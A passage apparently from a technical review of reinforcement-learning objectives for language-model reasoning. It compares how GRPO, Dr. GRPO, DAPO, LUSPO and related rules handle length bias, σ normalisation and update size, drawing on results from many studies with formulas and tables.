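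Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in March 2025 and found that it predates GRPO. PPO's formula sums the losses of an answer's tokens without dividing by length, but the PPO code in all five open-source projects they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided by length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over tokens only divides by a constant.

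The paper's code listing shows that the fix is small. The usual function multiplies the per-token losses by a mask that marks the answer's tokens, adds them up, and divides by the sum of the mask, which is the answer's length. The corrected function divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed in an answer. Any constant works, because the choice only affects the step size. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") combines this change with mean-centring.

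The main comparison used the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on MATH questions with binary rewards. Under both rules, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while with Dr. GRPO the growth was limited. On five mathematics test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was comparable.

A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker starting point for mathematics. GRPO again increased both accuracy and response length, a pattern that could be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO kept the length down. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO in the same work reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs, but the comparisons with GRPO used the smaller models.

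These runs cannot show which of the two divisions made the wrong answers longer, because Dr. GRPO removes both at once. The division by σ could affect length through the questions it favours, since it gives more weight to hard ones. It can also act directly if the reward contains a length penalty. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, consider a group of correct answers with rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, with the shortest answer earning 1. The mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and σ is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer's advantage is

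$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3$$

however small the penalty $\alpha$ is. When they trained with this division, answers shrank quickly and accuracy fell sharply. Liu and colleagues used no length penalty, so this exact effect was absent from their runs, but σ is clearly not neutral about length in general.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which adds the length division to a training rule that lacked it. Training remained stable, but the model performed worse. The paper's explanation, which agrees with the formula above, is that the update is no longer proportional to the gradient of expected reward. The test concerns performance, so it does not show how much the division lengthens answers.

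### Three ways to average one group

At almost the same time, *DAPO* proposed another fix, averaging over all tokens together instead of first averaging within each answer. The table compares the three rules for a group with two correct and two wrong answers, where each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Dr. GRPO's constant is set to 1,000. The table gives the token weights that result from averaging, in ten-thousandths, before they are multiplied by the advantages.

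| | Average per answer (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a token in a 100-token answer | 25 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Share of the total for each 100-token answer | 25% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Share of the total for each 1,000-token answer | 25% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Weight of a token in the longer answers if every answer doubles in length | 1.25 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

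GRPO weights every answer equally in the loss, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO weight every token equally. Within a group, the DAPO and Dr. GRPO losses differ only by a scaling factor. That factor changes with answer length, because DAPO's divisor grows as answers get longer and Dr. GRPO's is fixed.

The effect of dividing the loss by a token count depends on which tokens the trainer counts. The formula in *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in one group, so a question with long answers gets less weight than questions with shorter answers. If the trainer instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, as many implementations do, all questions in a step share one divisor. Their relative weights are then the same as with a fixed constant, and only the step size shrinks as answers grow.

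*DAPO* argues for averaging over tokens on the grounds that GRPO's rule makes it harder for the model to learn from good long solutions and penalizes gibberish and repetition too weakly, because these usually appear in very long answers. In ByteDance's runs, GRPO's averaging led to unhealthy growth in entropy and length. Switching to the token average raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME only from 41% to 42%, but *DAPO* credits it with steadier training and healthier growth in length. The runs already included a separate penalty for overlong answers, so the averaging rule was not the only thing limiting length.

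The objection to both repairs is that long answers dominate the update. In the example, the two long answers have 91% of the total weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that averaging over all of a group's tokens weights each answer in proportion to its length. This weighting is correct on average, since the policy gradient counts every token, but it makes each update noisier.

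He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, measured the noise. They sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B and computed the gradient for each. An answer's squared distance from the mean gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. If every answer carries the same signal and noise grows this way, the noise relative to the signal is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/L_i}}\ \text{(GRPO)},\qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i L_i}}{G}\ \text{(DAPO and Dr. GRPO)}$$

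The second is never smaller than the first. For the group in the table it is about 1.74 times as large, so GRPO's length bias comes with a meaningful reduction in noise.

### Three later rules

He and colleagues wanted the low noise without the bias. Their rule gives answer $i$ the weight

$$x_i=\frac1M\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_jL_j^{-\alpha}}$$

where $M$ is a constant. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives Dr. GRPO's averaging, and $\alpha=1$ gives the least noise under their assumptions. Values in between let long answers contribute more. The weights in a group always add up to $1/M$, so updates don't shrink as answers grow.

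The claim that the rule is unbiased for every $\alpha$ rests on a proof that treats each answer's length as fixed in advance and assumes that answers of every length estimate the same gradient. In practice, the length depends on what the model writes. With $\alpha=1$, the rule weights the answers within a group exactly as GRPO does, so it still favors short correct answers over long ones and long incorrect answers over short ones. It corrects only the part of GRPO's bias that arises because the group's total weight shrinks as answers get longer.

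Accepting some length bias to reduce noise can still be worthwhile. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model. With the new weights, the model reached that accuracy after 375 steps and finished 4.6 points higher. Since the new weights lean toward GRPO's, this suggests that noise from long answers was a bigger problem on this task than length bias.

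A second proposal lets training choose the weighting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, start from the token average and multiply each answer's weight by a factor that depends on its length relative to the group:

$$f_i=G\cdot\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_je^{g_j}},\qquad g_i=\left(1+r\,\frac{L_i-\bar L}{\text{std}(L)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\bar L$ is the group's average length and $r$ is a constant, set to 1/9. A positive $\lambda$ favours long answers, and a negative $\lambda$ favours short ones. The trainer starts at $\lambda=0$, which gives the plain token average, and updates $\lambda$ along with the model.

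Training $\lambda$ to increase the same objective as the model's parameters is questionable. Right after sampling, an answer's contribution to that objective is its advantage times its length, so $\lambda$ tends to rise if the long answers were right and fall if they were wrong. Counting successes more and failures less increases the objective, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model learns more from the next update.

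The experiments trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 mathematics problems for 160 steps. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight test sets.

| Rule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per answer (GRPO) | 35.9 | 42.8 | 51.8 |
| Average over all tokens | 36.5 | 42.6 | 51.9 |
| λ-GRPO | 37.8 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

λ-GRPO improved on GRPO by 1.0 to 1.9 points on average. Of the 24 combinations of model and test set, it won 16, tied one and lost seven. One test set, AMC, supplies about half of the average gain for the smallest and largest models.

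The first two rows are just as informative, because they isolate the averaging rule. Both use GRPO's advantages, with σ, and they never differ by more than 0.6 points. Lengths were close too. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO's answers settled at 680 to 700 tokens, while those of the other two rules settled at 660 to 690. These were short runs with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, which leaves less room for lengths to diverge than in long-reasoning training. (Larger comparisons of the averaging rules, including ScaleRL and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), belong to the next section.)

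### When removing the division makes answers longer

The third proposal produced the opposite of Dr. GRPO's result. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied GSPO, the variant that clips whole answers. GSPO raises an answer's probability ratio to the power $1/L$, which puts the factor $1/L$ back into the gradient. The paper's rule, LUSPO, cancels this factor by multiplying each answer's loss by its length. The table compares the two rules on text-only mathematics.

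| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average accuracy, four test sets | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| | Average answer length, tokens | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| | AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| | Average answer length, tokens | 6,757 | 11,014 |

LUSPO's answers were 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as GSPO's. The two results are compatible, because dividing by length pushes correct answers to be shorter and wrong answers to be longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues say these pressures roughly balance in GRPO, so the length bias matters little there. In GSPO, they argue, clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones from the update, so the correct answers dominate and the division favours the short ones.

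The accuracy gains may have another source, which is that multiplying by length restores the weight of questions that need long answers. These probably include competition problems like those on the AIME. The gain was smaller for a vision-language model. LUSPO averaged 45.6% on six test sets, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO, and one test set accounts for almost four fifths of its lead over GRPO.

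In the same work, whether answers grew or shrank could depend on the training data. With GSPO, the vision-language model's answers collapsed in length when it trained on questions about charts, diagrams and science. They grew when the training data also included competition mathematics, although the averaging rule was unchanged. LUSPO still scored 2.3 points higher than GSPO with the mixed data, so its advantage does not depend on preventing a collapse.

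### Why answers grow during training

If longer reasoning helps the model solve problems, an unbiased update will lengthen answers. This is the simplest explanation for the growth that remained under Dr. GRPO. It also fits Liu and colleagues' measurements of DeepSeek's models on 500 MATH questions. From the base model to R1-Zero, the average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, whereas wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor if the length division had driven the growth. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, so if DeepSeek's code matched it, the division did not contribute to the growth in R1-Zero's answers.

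Longer responses can help overall even if some of the added text doesn't. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero had shown self-reflection, such as rechecking a step. In nearly half the cases, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

Wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones, but that alone is poor evidence of a training bias. Liu and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that hard questions need more reasoning and also produce more errors. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in models with and without reinforcement learning. On MATH500, Phi-4's correct answers averaged 529 tokens and its wrong answers averaged 1,107.

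Fatemi and colleagues argue that answers get longer during training because longer wrong answers reduce the loss. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with PPO on four olympiad problems it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, yet answers grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. Useful reasoning can't explain this growth, since no answer was correct.

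Their analysis concerns PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 (the setting from the comparison with value models, unrelated to λ-GRPO). If the value model's predictions hardly change along an answer, a final error $R$ reaches a token $k$ places earlier as $\lambda^kR$. These advantages add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$ at the usual setting of 0.95, and their average over $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

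For a failure, $R$ is negative and the average penalty shrinks as the answer gets longer. This is partly the same averaging rule, here in PPO code, since the factor $1/T$ comes from dividing by length. The rest comes from $\lambda$, which works like a discount, so a later failure penalizes the early tokens less. The argument also assumes that the value model does not already predict failure. If it correctly predicted −0.5 for these problems, $R$ would be close to zero and the pressure toward longer answers would disappear.

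GRPO has no $\lambda$, so Fatemi and colleagues make a separate argument about GRPO. If an answer has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its final token, which ends the text, reduces the loss. But the same is true of every other token in a wrong answer, and correct answers raise the probability of their own final tokens. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so without the length division these two effects have equal total weight. The model then learns to stop later only if stopping later is correlated with success.

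They also object that Liu and colleagues looked only at the denominator, although a longer answer has more terms in the numerator too. This objection is right about the value of the loss, since just after sampling, an answer's average loss is minus its advantage, whatever its length. But training follows the gradient, where dividing by length does create a preference for long failed answers over short ones.

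Unsolvable problems lengthened responses under PPO but shortened them under GRPO. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train the same distilled model on four such problems, every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty acted, and outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Failures can lengthen answers under GRPO only in groups that also contain a success.

Answers do not always get longer on hard problems either. In three further sets of four problems, with average success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%, answers became shorter as accuracy rose, under both PPO and GRPO. The distilled model already wrote thousands of tokens per answer, whereas base models start with short answers. This may be why training shortens the distilled model's answers and lengthens those of base models.

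A short second phase of training can use this effect to shorten responses. Fatemi and colleagues trained two distilled models with PPO on eight MATH problems. Average response length over four test sets fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science questions. On the three mathematics sets, both models lost 1.2 to 3.2 points.

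### Learning from wrong answers without the division

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that responses grow longer because every token of an answer gets the same credit, which is then scaled by length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown puzzles. Under GRPO, wrong answers first got shorter and then grew substantially, while correct ones grew only slightly. A simplified method that raised the probability of correct answers and lowered that of wrong ones, with equal weights, produced the same pattern. When they trained on correct answers alone, length stayed nearly flat.

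This links the growth to learning from failures, but it doesn't establish that the length division is responsible. Equal credit for every token is unbiased on its own, as Dr. GRPO shows, and the study has no run that keeps the wrong answers and drops the division. The number of wrong answers also fell during training. Those that remained probably came from harder puzzles, which would raise their average length even if the model's response length on any given puzzle stayed the same. The model trained only on correct answers solved fewer puzzles, 53.6% compared with 71.4% for GRPO, so some of the extra length under GRPO may have been useful.

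Mu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment of theirs using the unbiased variant from Liu and colleagues. In the original experiment, limiting outputs to 8,192 tokens reduced accuracy more for the model trained only on wrong answers than for the one trained only on correct answers, so the model trained on wrong answers relied more on long answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the points lost to the limit in brackets.

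| Training rule | Trained on | AIME 2024, limited | AMC 2023, limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Wrong answers | 29.7 (−5.3) | 64.0 (−4.8) |
| GRPO | Correct answers | 30.3 (−3.8) | 67.1 (−2.4) |
| Unbiased variant | Wrong answers | 28.3 (−4.9) | 64.1 (−4.2) |
| Unbiased variant | Correct answers | 30.0 (−3.7) | 66.2 (−2.6) |

The difference remained without the length division. The extra loss from training on wrong answers fell from 1.5 to 1.2 points on the AIME and from 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC, changes that could easily be noise. Most of the reliance on long answers therefore seems to come from learning by elimination, which discourages the solutions the model tried but doesn't show it when to stop.

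## Experiments that compare the corrections

Several studies have compared the corrections in a common setup, and they disagree about how to handle σ. One favours dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, two large ones found almost no difference between the usual choices, and a smaller one found that GRPO's own division by the group's standard deviation worked best. Much of the disagreement may come from the size of the updates, which changes with the divisor and which few of the studies controlled.

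### Qwen3 at three levels of difficulty

*Part I*, a 2025 study by Alibaba and several universities, tested the corrections one at a time in a single codebase. The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, starting from both a base version and an "aligned" version of each that had already been post-trained. The training data were three sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, one easy, one medium and one hard. Every run used the same learning rate, with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question. The team then evaluated the models on six mathematics test sets.

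Removing the standard deviation made training on easy problems more stable and more accurate, and made little difference on hard ones. *Part I* likens this to difficulty bias. But these runs removed a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. That divisor is the same for every question in a step, so it changes only how the step size develops during training. If a fraction $P$ of all the answers in a batch are correct, the multiplier is

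$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

which rises from 2 at 50% correct to 7.1 at 98%. On easy problems the model soon gets nearly everything right, and the division then enlarges whatever signal is left. The result is some evidence that this growth can destabilize training, but it has no bearing on how GRPO weights questions.

In another comparison, every run subtracted the group mean and divided by either the group's or the batch's standard deviation. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better results for both base models, on easy and hard problems. The two rules weight questions differently, but they also take steps of different sizes. The variance of rewards over a batch is the average variance within groups plus the variance between questions, so the batch's standard deviation is usually larger. Suppose half the groups have one correct answer in eight and the other half have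 seven. Every group's standard deviation is 0.331 and the batch's is 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are 1.51 times as large, although both rules weight all these groups equally. *Part I* attributes the better results to smaller gradients. A lower learning rate for GRPO might have produced the same improvement.

Averaging the loss over all tokens worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B, especially on hard data. For the aligned version, averaging within each answer first worked better on most datasets.

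The study's recipe, Lite PPO, combines the group mean, the batch-level standard deviation and the token average with PPO's ordinary clipping, and it uses no value model. It beat GRPO and DAPO on both base models. On the smaller one, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed while Lite PPO kept improving. DAPO also differs from Lite PPO in its clipping, its filtering and its penalty for long answers, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered.

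The results appear as smoothed curves, and the published configuration lists a single seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). The shaded bands show how much each curve oscillates, not how much repeated runs would differ. One finding suggests that chance played a part. *Part I* reports that batch-level normalization gave steadier improvement when rewards were on a larger scale. But rescaling right-or-wrong rewards leaves normalized advantages unchanged, whether the trainer normalizes over a group or a batch, so the difference must come from run-to-run variation or from some other part of the code.

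### Mistral's null result

For its first reasoning models, described in *Magistral* (2025), Mistral compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the standard deviation over a minibatch (the answers used for one update), and not dividing them at all. Test scores and growth in answer length did not differ significantly among the three. Mistral chose minibatch normalization for all its other experiments.

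The training data may explain this. Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000, after removing badly formatted ones and ones its models never solved or solved too easily. If success rates lie between 20% and 80%, σ in large groups varies only between 0.4 and 0.5. Dividing by σ then changes the relative weight of two problems by a factor of at most 1.25, so any difference in test scores would be hard to see.

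Mistral's full reward also had small parts that should have been vulnerable to inflation. A correct answer in the required format earned 1, consistent use of one language earned another 0.1, and an answer near the length limit lost up to 0.1. If one of eight correct answers in a group was penalized for length, GRPO would give it the full −2.65. If the comparison used this reward, such groups were too rare or too harmless to affect length.

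### ScaleRL's 16,000-hour runs

The largest comparison is ScaleRL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how design choices affect long training runs. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 48 questions and 16 answers to each per step. For each run, they fitted a curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems:

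$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and $B$ measures how steeply the pass rate climbs. A correction can therefore raise the ceiling or only help the model approach it sooner.

Khatri and colleagues first changed one choice at a time in a recipe resembling GRPO, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results. They chose the batch-level version as marginally better and theoretically sound. For the loss, they compared averaging within each answer first, over all the tokens in a question's group, and over all the tokens in the batch. Averaging over the question's group, which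 is DAPO's printed formula, reached the highest ceiling.

Leaving unanimous groups out of the loss also raised the ceiling. This filter only makes the update larger because, unlike DAPO, it does not replace the questions it removes with new ones. A stronger filter, which permanently removed questions once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, also raised the ceiling, but it changes which questions the model learns from.

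Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Three repeats of the full recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise. Every variant's ceiling was within that margin of the full recipe's, including the variants that went back to group σ, to averaging within each answer, and to keeping unanimous groups. The variants did differ in efficiency, and the full recipe was slightly more efficient overall.

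Other changes had much larger effects. In the initial runs, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 answers raised the full recipe's ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645.

Two details of the setup would have reduced any effect of dividing by σ. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, which doubles σ compared with rewards of 1 and 0. An evenly split group then has a σ of exactly 1, so the division leaves its advantages unchanged. Even in a group of 16 where only one answer differs from the rest, the division multiplies the advantages by only 2.07. The optimizer settings also made steps nearly independent of the gradient's overall scale, as explained below.

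### REINFORCE++ and a baseline for the whole batch

REINFORCE++ computes both its mean and its standard deviation over the batch. According to *Part I*, the argument for this is that comparing answers only within one question can lead to reward hacking and poor generalization, especially when the answers are similar. In large batches, using a batch mean instead of a group mean mostly affects noise, as with the fixed baseline discussed earlier.

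Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, tested the baseline separately from σ. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,460 mathematics problems, with 128 answers per update. In one run, they sampled one answer to each of 128 questions and subtracted the batch mean. In the other, they sampled four answers to each of 32 questions and subtracted the group mean. Neither run divided by a standard deviation, and the runs were otherwise identical.

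The two runs performed about equally for nearly 4,000 updates. Over 30 evaluations on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the run using the batch mean led by an average of 0.43 percentage points, but over the last seven, the run using the group mean led by 0.22. Each run's accuracy typically changed by 0.8 points from one evaluation to the next, so neither lead is strong evidence of a difference.

This tie may not hold for other data, because all the training problems had initial success rates between 20% and 80%. If the rates are spread evenly over that range and the gradients of different answers are unrelated and equally long, as assumed earlier, using the batch mean adds about 14% to the noise compared with knowing each question's exact success rate. Estimating that rate from a group of four adds 33%, so the batch mean had a slight advantage. With success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% and groups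 of sixteen, the batch mean would add 50% and the group mean 7%. This may partly explain why Phan and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, found REINFORCE++ less stable than GRPO.

The choice of baseline also affects which averaging rule is safe. If $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $R_i$ its reward, subtracting the batch mean and averaging over all tokens gives the tokens a total weight of

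$$\frac{\sum_i A_iT_i}{\sum_i T_i}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,T)}{\bar T}$$

where $\bar T$ is the average length. If half the answers succeed after 1,000 tokens and half fail after 3,000, this is −0.25, so the update pushes tokens down more than it pushes them up. Averaging within each answer first makes the total zero. A group mean also brings it close to zero if answers to the same question have similar lengths.

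Hu and colleagues saw the imbalance cause trouble in a Qwen2.5-7B model that was learning to use a Python tool. They continued training from one checkpoint with each averaging rule for about 150 updates:

| | At the checkpoint | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 2,573 | 2,518 | 3,947 |
| Answers cut off at the limit | 18.8% | 17.2% | 45.3% |
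| Tool calls per answer | 3.87 | 4.01 | 2.18 |

This does not contradict the studies in which token averaging worked well, because those subtracted a group mean.

In the same work, an ordinary GRPO run on the tool task stopped calling the tool within about 200 steps. It ended with 30.3% average accuracy, compared with 37.0% for the full FlashREINFORCE recipe. The recipes differ in their baselines, in their use of σ and in how they handle answers from older copies of the model, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

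### Small models, code and robots

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares GRPO variants on a model with about one billion parameters, trained on GSM8K word problems for 80 steps. GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% with one seed and 54.4% with another, so its lead over GRPO was about as large as the difference between its two runs. All the variants were still improving when training stopped.

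In code generation, the type of reward can matter more early in training than at the end. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares a binary reward for passing every test with a graded reward for the fraction of tests passed. Under GRPO, the graded reward sped up early training but brought no lasting gain. Under RLOO, which does not divide by σ, the early gain was much weaker, and the final models solved 41.0% of problems in one attempt with the binary reward and 40.8% with the graded one. A plausible explanation is that GRPO's division by σ amplifies small differences in partial credit while complete solutions are rare.

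Mistral found a similar trade-off in a 24-billion-parameter model. With graded rewards it had to discard only a third as much data, but after 250 steps the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

Ge and colleagues, whose GSM8K results favoured GRPO, also tested a variant called IS-GRPO that separates two effects of σ. It selects each question with probability proportional to its σ. If the trainer then divides that question's gradient by σ, the two factors cancel on average:

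$$\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta p_i}{\sigma_i}=\frac{\sum_i\nabla_\theta p_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Each question still gets its own step size, but the average update again follows the plain success rate. With a 7-billion-parameter model, dividing by group σ, batch σ or nothing made no statistically significant difference, but IS-GRPO still performed slightly better. This suggests that adaptive steps can help without the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions, although the improvement may also be due to IS-GRPO sampling more questions of medium difficulty.

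Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) controlled update size most cleanly, though not in language models. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, they trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. They gave every update the same length, so that only its direction mattered, and ran each setting with five seeds. They tested GRPO with and without dividing by σ, and used the undivided version for their main results. They reasoned that σ can differ between groups by orders of magnitude when rewards are continuous, so dividing by it can give uninformative groups too much weight.

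### The results in one table

The table lists the comparisons on language models. "Batch σ" means subtracting the group mean and dividing by a standard deviation over the batch or minibatch. The *GDPO* row covers the tool-calling experiment described earlier, in which the model earned separate rewards for correctness and format.

| Study and setting | Comparison | Result | Runs per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
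| *Part I*: Qwen3-4B and 8B base, mathematics | Batch σ or group σ | Batch σ clearly better | 1 |
| *Part I*: Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Average over tokens or within answers | Tokens better for base model, answers for aligned | 1 |
| *Magistral*: Mistral model | Group σ, batch σ or none | No significant difference in scores or length | Not reported |
| Khatri and colleagues: 8B model, up to 4,000 GPU-hours | Group σ, batch σ or none | Similar, batch σ marginally better | 1 |
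| Khatri and colleagues: 8B model, 16,000 GPU-hours | Full recipe or one choice undone | Ceilings within 0.02 | 1, and 3 for the full recipe |
| Ge and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | Group σ or none | Group σ better by 2.1 to 4.2 points | 3 |
| Hu and colleagues: distilled 1.5B model, mathematics | Batch mean or group mean, both without σ | Within 0.5 points | 1 |
| Hu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | Average over tokens or within answers, with batch mean | 45.3% or 17.2% of answers cut off | 1 |
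| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*: 1B model, GSM8K | Dr. GRPO or GRPO | Dr. GRPO better by 0.3 and 1.8 points | 2 for Dr. GRPO, 1 for GRPO |
| *GDPO*: Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calls | Group σ or none | Accuracy 30.2% or 29.3%, correct format 76.3% or 0% | 5 |

### Update size as the main confound

Removing the division by σ from GRPO also shrinks its advantages. They shrink by a factor of two to three for binary rewards in groups of eight, and by far more when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. If the learning rate stays the same, the comparison mixes a change in how questions are weighted with a change in how far the model moves at each step. A fair test has to retune the learning rate for each rule.

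In the GSM8K experiment by Ge and colleagues, batch-level normalization scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than no division, although the two differ only in scale. Scale therefore accounts for between a third and a half of GRPO's lead over no division. More than half of the gain from HA-DW, the difficulty reweighting described earlier, also came from a constant multiplier.

In theory the optimizer should remove most of this effect. Adam and its variant AdamW, which most of these studies use, divide each parameter's average gradient $m$ by a running estimate of its typical size:

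$$\Delta\theta=\text{learning rate}\times\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon_{\text{Adam}}}$$

Here $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. Halving every gradient from the first step onward halves both $m$ and $\sqrt v$, so the update stays the same.

But the cancellation is incomplete if the scale changes during training. At its usual setting, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than many of these runs. If gradients halve midway through a 500-step run, $\sqrt v$ falls by only about a quarter by the end, so the steps are about a third shorter than before. A rule that makes gradients shrink as the model improves therefore acts like a falling learning rate, unlike a rule that keeps them large.

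The constant $\varepsilon_{\text{Adam}}$ also makes the step depend somewhat on the gradient's scale. If a parameter's typical gradient equals the constant, cutting the gradient to a third halves the step. Khatri and colleagues set the constant to $10^{-15}$, far below the common default of $10^{-8}$, to reduce this dependence. Many trainers also cap the total length of the gradient, which may affect GRPO's larger gradients but not the smaller ones. Removing σ also makes any KL penalty or entropy bonus two to three times as strong relative to the reward.

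Some trainers control the scale of the advantages directly. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes a version of RLOO that normalizes advantages over the batch and then rescales them to a fixed standard deviation of 0.3. A similar step allows a better comparison with GRPO, whose advantages always have a mean square of 1 in mixed groups. If the trainer discards unanimous groups and divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation over the batch, the resulting advantages also have a mean square of 1. The two rules then differ only in how they distribute the total squared advantage among questions.

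Mistral's comparison of group and minibatch normalization comes close to this design because its recipe discards unanimous groups before normalizing. ScaleRL's comparison is also close, and both found little difference. *Part I* gives a formula that divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards, which also includes the differences between questions, so the two rules it compared had different scales.

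### Batch size, clipping and the choice of model

Even with perfectly matched steps, the better rule can depend on the size of the batch. Wei and colleagues describe an update by two numbers. One is the alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between its average direction and the true policy gradient. The other is its noise scale $\nu$, the variance of a single answer's estimate relative to the squared length of the average update. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is roughly

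$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

They use this formula to compare GRPO with PPO, but it applies to any two rules. Suppose a biased rule has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=500$, and an unbiased rule has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 128 answers per batch, the biased rule is better aligned, at 0.41 against 0.34. With 4,096 answers, the unbiased rule is better aligned, at 0.90 against 0.85. Two careful studies could therefore rank the same rules differently because one had enough GPUs to use larger batches.

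Clipping can also change how the corrections rank. In *Part I*, raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 helped aligned models but had little effect on base models, where clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens. Khatri and colleagues found that the upper limit in DAPO's loss changed the performance ceiling. Comparing rules for σ at only one clipping setting may therefore favour the rule that suits that setting.

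Most of the small studies test Qwen models on mathematics. If a model saw the test problems or close variants before reinforcement learning, part of its improvement may be better recall, which almost any reasonable update could produce. *Part I* warns that its conclusions may not carry over to other model families because their pretraining differs. Aligned Qwen3 models also improved by only about 2% in its experiments, which leaves little room for one rule to outperform another. The Mistral result is useful because it comes from a different model family.

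### How much repeated runs differ

Comparisons of single runs can mislead because results vary with the seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differ only in their seeds. On the AIME, their single-attempt accuracy ranged from 7.6% to 8.7%, and their pass@256 from 43.3% to 47.8%. Many of the gains in the table above are smaller than this 4.5-point spread in pass@256.

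The usual approximation for the number of runs per rule that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ is

$$n\approx\frac{16s^2}{d^2}$$

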